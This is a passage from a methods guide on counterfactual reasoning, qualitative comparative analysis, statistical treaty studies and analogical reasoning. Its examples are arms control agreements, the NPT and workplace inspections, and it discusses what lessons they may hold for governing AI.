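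Historians often estimate that without spies, the Soviets would have first tested an atomic bomb in 1950 or 1951 instead of 1949. This counterfactual is careful because it allows for other ways the Soviets could have learned the same things. The historian Richard Rhodes, who favours 1951, assumes that without spies they would have learned about plutonium in August 1945, when the US government published an official report on its bomb project.

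The weak step in the argument is the inference that a country whose ideas leak will lose its lead. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb in October 1945, but it still needed almost four years to test one. Britain had scientists at Los Alamos but did not have a bomb until 1952. Only about 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost was for scientific work, and most of the money went on building and running enormous plants. A rival who stole the design still had to find uranium and build the plants. The bomb case therefore supports Ord's forecast only if AI rivals can quickly use the ideas they steal, which depends on whether they already have the computing power and skilled staff.

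Ord admits that only the Soviets had such success at spying, perhaps because many Western intellectuals sympathised with communism, but guesses that spying will remain very effective. Researchers can test that guess against evidence from AI companies since 2022. Ord's advice to work on safety alongside capabilities is sounder than the forecast behind it, because even though a two-year lead would leave plenty of time for safety work, a project that can't rule out a two-month lead would be unwise to put that work off.

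### The charge that counterfactuals mirror the analyst's theory

The historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as "parlour games", and critics have long complained that authors invent the alternative history that suits them. *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock 1998) found evidence of this among professional observers of world politics. Experts tended to reject scenarios in which a small change would have redirected history if those scenarios undermined their preferred explanation of the past. In a second study, experts embraced such scenarios when they could use them to claim that their failed forecasts had almost come true. Both tendencies were stronger among experts with a greater need for closure and simplicity.

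Someone who believes that scientific secrecy works will find it easy to imagine a German graphite reactor, while a sceptic will be sure that Germany would have failed anyway. Levy concedes that counterfactuals depend on theory even more than ordinary historical research does. Explicit rules can't remove that dependence, but they make an author's bias easier to see. Richard Ned Lebow argues that if the archduke had survived in 1914, Russia's growing strength would have pushed Germany into a defensive strategy by 1917 and made war much less likely. Levy finds that future plausible, but thinks German leaders would have foreseen it and gone to war earlier to prevent it. Because both explain their reasoning, readers can see that they disagree about how German leaders would have reacted, and can look for evidence about that.

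Researchers can also use the rules to detect a counterfactual that suits its author. Heisenberg said in 1967 that his colleagues had given up on graphite because air between Bothe's blocks had spoiled the measurement, which put the blame on Bothe. His claim was specific enough for Park and colleagues to check by simulating the experiment. They found that even 1 percent of air would have more than doubled the absorption. Bothe's corrected data closely match the absorption expected from graphite with the impurities Hanle measured and no air gaps.

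## Finding combinations of conditions with qualitative comparative analysis

Counterfactual reasoning helps explain one case at a time, so researchers need another method to find a pattern across ten or thirty. Mill's methods fail when causes work only in combination or when different causes lead to the same outcome. The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) in 1987 to handle these situations. QCA treats each condition as a set that a case either belongs to or doesn't, and uses logic to find the combinations of sets whose members share an outcome.

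The question about near misses suits QCA well, because it asks whether protecting staff speeds up corrections only where a regulator can order them.

### Turning evidence into set membership

A case is either in (1) or out (0) of a crisp set, but it can belong partly to a fuzzy set, with a score anywhere between 0 and 1. Assigning these scores is called calibration. Krogslund, Choi and Poertner (2015), in *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground*, explain that the researcher has to fix three anchors: full membership, full non-membership, and the crossover point of 0.5. For the set of industries that correct hazards quickly, the anchors might be six months or less for a score of 1, two years for 0.5, and five years or more for 0. The codebook should give the reasons for these anchors. A score of 0.4 means that the industry is partly in the set but more out than in; it is not a probability. Researchers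 avoid a score of exactly 0.5 because it would leave a case on neither side of the crossover point.

Here are scores for eight invented industries.

| Industry | Protects staff who report | Regulator can order corrections | Insurers press for safety | Corrects hazards quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
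| E | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| F | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| G | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| H | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A case's membership in a combination is its lowest score among the combined conditions, so B's membership in "protection and a powerful regulator" is 0.7. A case's membership in the absence of a condition is 1 minus its score for that condition.

Two measures describe how well the data fit the claim that a combination is sufficient for the outcome. With X for a case's membership in the combination and Y for its membership in the outcome, they are:

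consistency = sum of min(X, Y) ÷ sum of X

coverage = sum of min(X, Y) ÷ sum of Y

For protection with a powerful regulator, the X scores from A to H are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, for a total of 3.2. Adding the smaller of X and Y for each industry gives 2.8, and adding the Y scores gives 3.8. Consistency is therefore 2.8 ÷ 3.2, or 0.88, and coverage is 2.8 ÷ 3.8, or 0.74. An industry lowers consistency if it has more of the combination than of the outcome, as G does, and lowers coverage if it has the outcome without the combination, as D does.

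The test for a necessary condition starts from the outcome, so it divides by the sum of Y. For a powerful regulator on its own, this gives 3.6 ÷ 3.8, or 0.95. Researchers usually want at least 0.9 before they call a condition necessary.

### The truth table

A truth table has one row for each possible combination of conditions, so three conditions make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows. Each industry goes in the row that its scores round to.

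| Protection | Powerful regulator | Insurers | Industries | Quick correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | B, C | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | D | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | E | No |
| Yes | No | No | F, G | No |
| No | No | No | H | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | None | Unknown |
| No | No | Yes | None | Unknown |

In a fuzzy analysis, software calculates the consistency of each row from all the cases and counts the row as a success if it reaches a cut-off, here 0.75. E's row just misses, at 0.71. Rutten (2025) points out in *Making degreeness count in QCA* that after this step the analysis no longer uses the fuzzy scores and treats every row as a yes or a no.

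The next step is Boolean minimisation. If two successful rows differ in only one condition, that condition made no difference and can be dropped. The first two rows differ only in the insurers, which leaves protection with a powerful regulator. The first and third differ only in protection, which leaves a powerful regulator with insurers. The result is that hazards get corrected quickly when there is:

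(protection AND a powerful regulator) OR (a powerful regulator AND pressure from insurers)

The two empty rows are called logical remainders, and assumptions about them can change the answer. If industries in both rows would have corrected hazards quickly, then every row with pressure from insurers would be a success, and the second path would consist only of pressure from insurers. Researchers get a parsimonious solution by making any such assumption that shortens the formula, a complex solution by making none, and an intermediate solution by making only those they find plausible. Here a government could conclude from the parsimonious solution that insurers can replace a regulator, although no industry in the data had tried it.

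Methodologists disagree about which solution to report. Baumgartner (2014) argues in *Parsimony and Causality* that only the most parsimonious formulas reflect causes, but concedes that deriving them with QCA often requires untenable assumptions. Anyone using the result for policy should at least ask to see the longer and shorter formulas, and the empty rows used to derive the shorter one.

### Arms control in Europe

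Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, applied QCA to 22 agreements between rivals, from the peace treaties after the First World War to the Minsk agreements of 2015 on eastern Ukraine. All were legally binding. Lippert left out export controls and humanitarian bans, which have other purposes, and chose four conditions:

- **Great power rivalry:** at least two parties were great powers and rivals.
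- **National limits:** the agreement capped a country's total weapons or troops.
- **Demilitarisation:** the agreement restricted forces in a particular area, such as an island or a buffer zone.
- **Delegation:** the parties handed monitoring or enforcement to an outside body. Lippert scored this from nine features.

The first three conditions are crisp and the fourth is fuzzy. The outcome, success, is also fuzzy and depends mainly on how long an agreement worked. An agreement that worked for up to ten years scores 0, and one that worked for ten to twenty years scores 0.4. An agreement that lasted longer but then broke down scores 0.6. One that is still in effect, grew into a similar agreement or outlived the rivalry scores 1. Lippert treats these rules as guidelines and also considers whether the parties went to war. Thirteen agreements scored 1, four scored 0 and five fell in between.

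This scale favours recent agreements. The Georgian ceasefire of 2008 scored 1 after sixteen years because it still held, while the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) scored 0.4 for fifteen years of operation. Lippert acknowledges that some agreements may count as successes only because they are new. Lippert also used later conflict as evidence of great power rivalry. Since war lowers an agreement's success score, the condition and the outcome partly measure the same thing.

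The 22 agreements fill nine of the sixteen possible rows.

| Delegation | National limits | Demilitarised area | Great power rivalry | Agreements | Consistency with success | Consistency with failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Spitsbergen, Åland, Lausanne, Montreux | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Cyprus, Transdniestria, Belfast | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | No | No | No | Western European Union | 1.00 | 0.00 |
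| Yes | Yes | No | No | Balkans | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Kosovo, Georgia, Minsk | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Washington naval treaty, German settlement of 1990 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Peace treaties after each world war | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | London naval treaties, Anglo-German naval treaty, INF, CFE | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| No | No | Yes | No | Tartu, Moscow 1940 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

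Lippert counted the first four rows as successes and minimised them to three paths, with a combined consistency of 1 and coverage of 0.53. The last two rows are the paths to failure, with a combined consistency of 0.77 and coverage of 0.68. No single condition was necessary for either outcome.

The more important failure path covers national limits between rival great powers, with no delegation and no demilitarised area. An agreement's failure score is 1 minus its success score, so the four agreements on this path score 1 (the London treaties), 1 (the Anglo-German treaty), 0.4 (INF, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles) and 0.6 (CFE). Dividing their total of 3.0 by four gives a consistency of 0.75. Dividing it by 6.8, the total failure score of all 22 agreements, gives a coverage of 0.44.

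Lippert proposed four hypotheses, each about a pair of conditions, and judged each by whether its pair appeared in a path. Both hypotheses about failure passed, because their pairs are part of the path just described, but neither hypothesis about success did. However, a path made of four conditions shows only that the four together went with failure. Testing whether a pair is enough on its own requires calculating that pair's consistency, which anyone can do from Lippert's published scores.

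| Hypothesis | Lippert's verdict | Consistency of the pair alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry with national limits leads to failure | Supported | 0.53 |
| Rivalry without delegation leads to failure | Supported | 0.38 |
| Delegation with demilitarisation leads to success | Not upheld | 0.81 |
| Delegation with rivalry leads to success | Not upheld | 0.70 |

The two rejected hypotheses fit the data better than the two supported ones. Great power agreements without delegation succeeded more often than they failed, largely because of four interwar demilitarisation agreements. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Lippert's, that peacetime limits on great powers' national forces tended to fail without either an outside body or a demilitarised area.

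Even this claim doesn't show whether an outside body would have saved those agreements, which is what a treaty drafter would most like to know. Finding out would take cases with delegation, national limits and rivalry but no demilitarised area, and that row is empty. The nearest cases are the peace treaties that the victors imposed after the two world wars. A treaty between rival powers to cap computing power for AI, with an international inspectorate, would probably belong in the empty row.

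The row with Kosovo, Georgia and Minsk is contradictory because the same conditions led to two successes and a failure. A researcher can respond by rechecking the scores, adding a condition or dropping cases. Lippert kept the row and looked for an explanation in the history. Russia may have been content with the situation in Georgia, where it controlled the territory it wanted, but considered Ukraine too important to lose. If so, the analysis lacks a condition for how much a great power has at stake.

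### American treaty decisions

*Brakeman or booster?* (Böller 2022) studies 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021. The United States was a "brakeman" in the nine where it withdrew from a treaty, failed to ratify it or refused to join, and a "booster" in the other fifteen. Each case is a decision, so the INF Treaty appears twice, once for ratification and once for withdrawal. The outcome and the four conditions are all crisp, meaning each is coded as either present or absent. The conditions are a Republican president, a strong conservative faction in the Senate, a lack of reciprocity in the treaty, and a date after the Cold War.

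Two paths led to the brakeman role. One was a Republican president and a strong conservative faction in the Senate. The other was a Democratic president and a treaty that seemed to lack reciprocity, such as the ban on landmines, which Russia and China had not joined. Together the paths have a consistency of 1 and cover eight of the nine brakeman decisions, a coverage of 0.89. The exception is the 2001 withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which has the same values on all four conditions as two treaties that the United States supported.

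These figures look much better than Lippert's, partly because Böller reports the parsimonious solution and Lippert reports the intermediate one. The data fill ten of the sixteen rows. The path for Democratic presidents spans four rows, but two are empty and the other two contain only three decisions. Böller also gives the intermediate solution, which splits this path in two. One part adds two conditions, a strong conservative faction and a date after the Cold War, and the other covers only the SALT II treaty of 1979.

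SALT II also shows how much can depend on a single coding decision. Böller classed it as lacking reciprocity because Americans saw the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as a violation of its spirit. If it were classed as reciprocal, it would share a truth-table row with two treaties that the United States supported in the 1960s, making that row contradictory. On the Republican path, four of the five decisions were made under President Trump, so it is hard to separate the effect of a conservative Senate from that of one president. Evidence from within the INF case helps here, because both the Obama and Trump administrations accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but only Trump's withdrew. This at least suggests that the violation alone was not enough to cause withdrawal.

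### Random patterns and small changes

Critics of QCA say that it finds patterns in random data and that its results change when a researcher alters a few scores.

Hug (2013), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, tested the second charge with data on sixteen rich countries. The original analysis had found two paths to a strong welfare state: strong unions and a corporatist economy (in which unions, employers and the state bargain together), combined with either a strong left-wing party or a homogeneous society. Hug repeated the analysis sixteen times, leaving out a different country each time. The result changed only when the missing country was Ireland or Belgium. Belgium was the only country with a strong welfare state but without a homogeneous society, so without it homogeneity seemed essential.

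Hug then changed one country's outcome at a time to simulate a coding error, and got a different answer in four of sixteen runs. With two errors, only a minority of runs gave the original answer, though the share is just under 40 percent in Hug's text and 17.5 percent in the accompanying table. Hug accepts QCA as a test of strict hypotheses with error-free data, but doubts that social scientists often have either.

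Krogslund and colleagues reanalysed three published fuzzy-set studies and found that small changes in the anchors or cut-offs produced very different and often contradictory results. In their example, the set of rich countries, ten countries lie within 10 percent of the crossover point if it is set at average income per head, and twelve others do if it is set at the median. When the researchers added randomly generated variables, QCA was highly likely to include them in its paths.

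Lippert's result is just as sensitive. Lippert calls the CFE treaty difficult to assess, and thinks it largely achieved its aim of preventing a major war between NATO and Russia. If its success score were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the main failure path would have a consistency of 0.70. That is no higher than the consistency of the rows Lippert declined to count as successes, so the path would disappear and both supported hypotheses would lose their support. Lowering the cut-off to 0.70 would instead count three more rows as successes, and demilitarisation combined with great power rivalry would become a path to success covering eleven agreements. The article also scores the Montreux Convention and the Georgian ceasefire as including demilitarisation, but its online supplement scores both as not including it. With the supplement's scores, demilitarisation would no longer be part of the path that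 covers Spitsbergen and Åland.

The harshest critics, Lucas and Szatrowski (2014), call the method "a nonanalytic means to identify asymmetric causal illusions" in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis in Critical Perspective*. The political scientist Ingo Rohlfing notes that their first simulation contained a mistake. *The Usefulness of QCA Under Realist Assumptions* (2014) replies that Lucas and Szatrowski misunderstood the method, and that it reveals alternative routes to an outcome and distinguishes necessary causes from sufficient ones. Miscoding and missing cases harm every method, as defenders point out, but a single error does more damage when a row contains only one or two cases, as five of Lippert's nine rows do.

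The criticism about random data has led to practical tests. *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* proposes a permutation test. The researcher shuffles the outcomes among the cases many times and counts how often chance produces an equally strong result. The test also adjusts for the number of combinations examined, because a search through many combinations is likely to find some strong results by chance.

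Lippert's table is small enough to illustrate the idea by hand. Thirteen of the 22 agreements were full successes, so after a shuffle, a row with one agreement would still look like a perfect path to success 59 percent of the time. Two rows have only one agreement, and at least one of them would look perfect in 84 percent of shuffles. The paths that rest on the Western European Union and Balkan agreements are therefore very weak evidence. The evidence for the main failure path is stronger, because a given row of four agreements would reach a failure consistency of 0.75 in only about 2 percent of shuffles.

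That figure is too favourable because Lippert examined nine rows for two outcomes and the four agreements were not independent. The London and Anglo-German naval treaties both collapsed in the lead-up to the Second World War, and INF and CFE both broke down as Russia's relations with the West worsened, so the path may rest on two events rather than four.

QCA can also miss real causes. In *Power and False Negatives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)*, Rohlfing (2018) examined 63 published truth-table analyses and found that, even on favourable assumptions, about half had low statistical power (a poor chance of detecting a real pattern). Adding cases would help, but according to *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, larger datasets are harder to keep free of errors. The best protection in a study of twenty or thirty cases is to use few conditions, repeat the analysis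 with each disputed score changed and each case removed in turn, and report which paths remain. Krogslund and colleagues recommend showing the results for all possible cut-offs before arguing for one of them.

### QCA in AI governance

No published QCA appears to compare past technologies to inform AI governance. The nearest studies compare present-day governments. Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance?*, asked why eight countries, including the United States, China and Brazil, centralise or decentralise their governance of AI. They found that rich countries tend to decentralise if their AI research is strong and centralise if it is weak. The study's three conditions give eight possible combinations for only eight countries, so miscoding a single country could change the answer. The study also doesn't assess whether the governments' choices work. *Ready but irresponsible?* uses QCA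 to examine why countries that are well prepared for AI don't always use it accountably.

Most historical studies made for AI have too few cases for QCA. With four conditions, a truth table has sixteen rows, and the five agreements that Wasil and colleagues compared would leave at least eleven of them empty. Vaynman and Volpe's 29 episodes are a better starting point, because they are already coded for two conditions and include all four combinations. A researcher could add the two causes that Scharre and Lamberth consider most important, a weapon's military value and the number of states that have to cooperate. But sixteen of the episodes share one combination of the original conditions, and the rarest combination has only two episodes. The added conditions would split each combination into four rows, so at least two rows would be empty.

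## Using statistical studies of many cases

With hundreds of cases, researchers can estimate how much an outcome tends to change when a condition is present (the average effect) and how common the outcome is across all the cases (the base rate). They can also check whether a famous case is typical.

Base rates help in judging how well a theory predicts. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert 2025) includes a study with Jordan Becker of when the stronger side in an arms agreement accepts a loss of relative military power. Their theory was right about 23 of 29 European agreements. The stronger side accepted a loss in only seven of them, so always predicting "no loss" would have been right about 22. The theory did identify four of the seven losses, but it also wrongly predicted a loss in three other agreements.

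### Whether treaties work on average

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of research on whether treaties achieve their aims. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies with quantitative estimates of a treaty's effects, Hoffman recounts in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders. Only trade and finance treaties made measurable progress towards their goals. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average.

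Outside trade and finance, treaties did better if they had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This counts against Wasil and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from five security agreements, that verification is essential. It doesn't refute that conclusion, because the average combines very different kinds of oversight. Inspectors who count missiles may achieve more than a committee that reads governments' reports on their own human rights records.

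A treaty drafter also can't use the review to estimate how much an enforcement clause would achieve. To combine studies of outcomes as different as child labour and migration, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A study with four times as much data has about half the standard error, so the same effect gets a Z-statistic about twice as large. The combined figure therefore depends both on how much data each study had and on how much the treaties changed.

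A bigger difficulty is that governments choose which treaties to join. If they accept sanctions only in treaties they already mean to obey, enforcement will look effective even if nobody is punished. Statisticians call this selection into treatment, where the treatment is the condition they are studying. Selection can also make a treaty look harmful. The review associates the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them. If so, some of the apparent harm may reflect which governments signed.

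A review can't remove selection bias in the original studies, but it can check whether the more rigorous studies reach different results. The team planned this comparison in its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. It also planned there to compare results by enforcement, so it did not choose that comparison after seeing the results, though it defined enforcement more loosely in the protocol and included "naming and shaming".

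Studies found the largest treaty effects when they measured from signing, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from entry into force. Hoffman infers that treaties work through the social pressure of negotiation, but the same pattern would appear if governments tended to sign treaties after they had already begun to change their policies.

### States that would have complied anyway

Selection also makes it hard to tell whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington research organisation CSIS, describes three types of member. Some states never wanted the bomb and gave up nothing by joining. Others wanted it but joined under pressure from allies or to get civilian technology, and inspections then made it harder to build one. In a third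 group, one government joined, and a later government with more interest in nuclear weapons stayed because of the consequences of leaving. The treaty made no difference to the first group, but researchers can't easily identify those states because every member has reason to claim it never wanted the bomb.

CSIS discusses 13 statistical studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address the selection problem by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then matching country-years (one country in one year) inside the treaty with similar country-years outside it. They estimated that members had a 1.14 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 percent for non-members.

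Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure. Suppose two states have the same rivals, wealth and allies, but the leader of one secretly wants a bomb and therefore stays out of the treaty. Researchers using matching would treat the two as equivalent and attribute to the treaty a difference caused by what their leaders want. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that unmeasured factors would need quite a large effect to reverse their finding. The treaty therefore probably restrained some states, although the nearly sixfold difference may overstate how much. Their finding also shows the limits of Hoffman's averages, since a category of treaties with no measurable effect overall can include one with a large effect.

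### Inspectors who go where the danger is

Regulators create the opposite kind of selection, because they send inspectors to the most dangerous places. In testimony to the US Congress in 2012, Levine explained how this can mislead studies of workplace safety. Inspectors often visit after an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces have more injuries than others, and inspections can look useless or even harmful. But injuries usually fall back after a sudden rise whether or not anyone visits, so comparing injuries before and after an inspection makes inspections look better than they are. Inspections also lead companies to keep fuller records, which can raise the number of reported injuries. Injuries reported by very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few of them heavily for poor record-keeping.

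California's safety agency made it possible to avoid these problems by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 uninspected ones in the same industries and regions. It counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, and inspections give companies no new reason to report those. Inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

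The study was not quite a randomised trial. As the US Department of Labor noted in a review, the researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the draw, so they had to construct the comparison group themselves. That group may have included workplaces that the agency selected but never inspected. The department rated the evidence of causation as "moderate".

Later studies used different methods and also found that inspections reduce injuries. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, examined a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random, and found that inspections reduced serious injuries by 9 percent over five years. Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that OSHA used as a cutoff for targeting inspections.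 These workplaces should be nearly alike except in how likely they are to be inspected. These studies don't prove that inspecting AI laboratories would work, but they provide much stronger evidence that inspections can reduce harm than any comparison of a few treaties does.

A voluntary programme can appear effective because it admits only companies with good results. OSHA reports that companies in its Voluntary Protection Programs have injury rates far below their industries' averages, but companies need a below-average rate to join and stay in. Levine imagines 100 companies that adopt the programme's methods, which in this example have no effect. Some will have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and only those can join, so the members will appear to have improved. A study of voluntary AI safety commitments would make the same mistake if it looked only at companies that had kept them.

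### Why a few dozen technologies rarely settle anything

There are far fewer past technologies than workplaces. If 8 of 10 regimes with inspections succeeded, compared with 4 of 10 without them, inspections would appear to double the success rate.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if inspections made no difference. There are 125,970 ways to choose which 12 of the 20 regimes succeed, and in 10,695 of them (8.5 percent) at least eight successes fall in the inspected group. Counting equally large gaps in the other direction doubles this percentage, so the p-value is about 0.17. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

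Inspections may still have an effect. Even if they raised the success rate from 40 to 80 percent, a study of this size would find a statistically significant effect only about a quarter of the time. Small changes to the data also make a large difference to the results.

| Change to the example | Successes with inspections | Successes without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.17 |
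| One inspected success becomes a failure | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.37 |
| One more inspected success, one fewer uninspected | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.02 |
| Twice as many regimes | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.02 |
| Every regime has an exact copy, so only half count | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.52 |

Changing two disputed codes is enough to turn an inconclusive result into a publishable one. Using country-years as observations doesn't fully solve the problem, because a dataset with many rows may still contain few events. CSIS notes that so few states have acquired nuclear weapons that recoding a handful of events can change a study's findings.

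The last row of the table shows what happens when regimes copy one another. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* found that ratifying one environmental treaty sometimes makes a state more likely to ratify another, though relatively few treaties had such links. Similarly, the people who drew up rules for recombinant DNA knew what had happened with the atomic bomb, so the two episodes provide less evidence than two unrelated ones would.

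A small study can detect a very large effect. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 12 types of medical device that the FDA moved on its own initiative from its strictest class of regulation to a moderate one. The FDA picks devices that have proved relatively safe, so Rogers compared the 12 types with three groups: devices that the FDA reclassified later, devices for similar ailments, and devices with similar records before the change. Patents and new device submissions for the 12 types rose by at least 140 percent relative to each group.

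The effect on safety is much less clear. Serious adverse events rose, but not by a statistically significant amount, and Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* describes these results as mixed and somewhat noisy. Twelve device types were enough to show that innovation more than doubled, but not to rule out a moderate increase in harm. Someone deciding whether to relax a safety rule needs to know about harm at least as much as about innovation. Rogers also warns that the estimates apply to the safer devices within each class, so they don't show what would happen if the FDA relaxed its rules for a device chosen at random.

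### Combining statistics with case studies

A nested design uses statistics to choose cases for closer study. The researcher runs a regression, which predicts each case's outcome from its conditions, to pick out typical cases, which it predicts well, and deviant cases, which it predicts badly. Process tracing in a typical case can then test the supposed mechanism. If a deviant case reveals a missing cause, the researcher codes that cause for every case and runs the regression again. Otherwise, the new cause may be only an ad hoc explanation for one bad prediction.

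Mathy (2023), in *Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?*, combines QCA with regression and then looks briefly at the exceptions. The treaty bans nuclear weapons and entered into force in January 2021. Of the 197 states that could join, 68 had ratified it, 27 had only signed, 40 had only voted to adopt it, and 62 had done none of these.

Mathy tested four conditions: pressure from other states in the region, earlier membership of a nuclear-weapon-free zone, a local group campaigning for disarmament, and dependence on nuclear weapons for security, meaning that the state had its own or relied on an ally's. In the QCA, states tended to commit if they faced regional pressure, already belonged to a nuclear-free zone and did not depend on nuclear weapons. This combination covers 83 states, with a consistency of 0.85 and 13 exceptions. Mathy then ran a logistic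 regression, which estimates how each variable changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here ratification. The same three conditions had significant effects, but local campaign groups did not.

The regression also tests whether each condition matters on average, and whether the result holds under a stricter definition of commitment. But it uses the same states and nearly the same measurements as the QCA, so any mistake in them would affect both analyses. Regional pressure is the most doubtful measurement. Mathy calculates it from the share of a state's regional partners that joined before the treaty entered into force, so each state's decision helps to determine its neighbours' scores. Neighbours that all disliked nuclear weapons might have joined without influencing one another. Researchers could use case studies to check whether officials discussed their neighbours' decisions and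 changed position because of them.

Singapore, one of the exceptions, abstained when the treaty came to a vote, even though it faced strong regional pressure, belonged to a nuclear-free zone and had no security cost as Mathy measured it. Singapore lets the United States use its naval bases, and it had failed to get wording into the treaty letting each state decide whether nuclear weapons could pass through its territory. Mathy concludes that the measure of security costs was too narrow. That is plausible, but a broader measure would have to apply to every state that hosts American forces, including any that joined the treaty. Argentina is harder to explain. The head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) blamed American pressure, but Mathy treats the case as unresolved and calls for more intensive case studies.

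Cases that fit the prediction can also raise doubts about a statistical result. Chile had two ICAN partner organisations and Ecuador had none, but both committed to the treaty, which suggests that local campaigners made little difference. But Ecuador's representative said delegates would not have been there without the tenacity of civil society, and Mathy accepts that global campaigning was important in creating the treaty. The dataset records only whether a state had a local partner group, so it can't measure the effect of an international campaign that reached every delegation.

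## Checking whether a lesson carries over to AI

Even when a finding about the past is sound, a researcher has to check whether AI has the features that made it true. For example, inspectors can detect uranium enrichment from some distance because the centrifuges scatter distinctive particles. This method would not help in policing AI, because training a model leaves no obvious equivalent. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts this among the major differences between nuclear and AI verification.

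### Why counting similarities is not enough

In 1921 John Maynard Keynes divided an analogy into parts. The positive analogy is the set of features two things share, and the negative analogy is the set of differences between them. The neutral analogy is the set of features of the first thing that the second may or may not have. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out such comparisons in a table with a column for each thing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). Baker's comparison of nuclear and AI verification doesn't use these terms but fits them well.

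| Part of the analogy | Examples from Baker |
|---|---|
| Positive | The equipment has both peaceful and harmful uses, and inspectors would work near secrets |
| Negative | Nuclear weapons had clearly shown their danger before negotiations began, and the supply chain for advanced chips is more concentrated than the one for uranium |
| Neutral | Inspecting AI may or may not be affordable, and inspectors may or may not be able to do it without learning secrets |

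Neustadt and May taught officials to make similar lists, hoping to slow what War on the Rocks calls the "plunge toward action". In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they also asked officials to separate what they knew about a situation from what was unclear and what they presumed. A summary of the book by NASA's history office adds the useful question of what new evidence might change a presumption.

Whether a lesson carries over depends on how each similarity or difference affects the conclusion, not on how many there are. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant made the conclusion somewhat more probable, but some resemblances make it less probable. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica is more like Mars today than like Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when the planet was probably warmer,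 but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold makes life harder. Differences can also strengthen an argument. Chips differ from uranium in having a concentrated supply, which should make them easier to control.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nobody has found an acceptable general rule for drawing conclusions from analogies. Someone has to judge which similarities and differences are relevant, and that depends on the subject.

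### Finding the connection that matters

In 1932 Britain's House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer owed the customer reasonable care because carelessness could foreseeably cause harm and the customer had no chance to examine the drink first. Courts later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repairs made a lift collapse. They did not apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A crane looks much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer does, but that resemblance did not affect who was responsible.

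The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a similar test in 2010. In the original case, the features the two cases share must be clearly connected to the further feature the researcher wants to infer. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no difference that would break it. The researcher therefore starts by explaining why something worked in the past, then looks for differences that would keep that explanation from applying to the new case.

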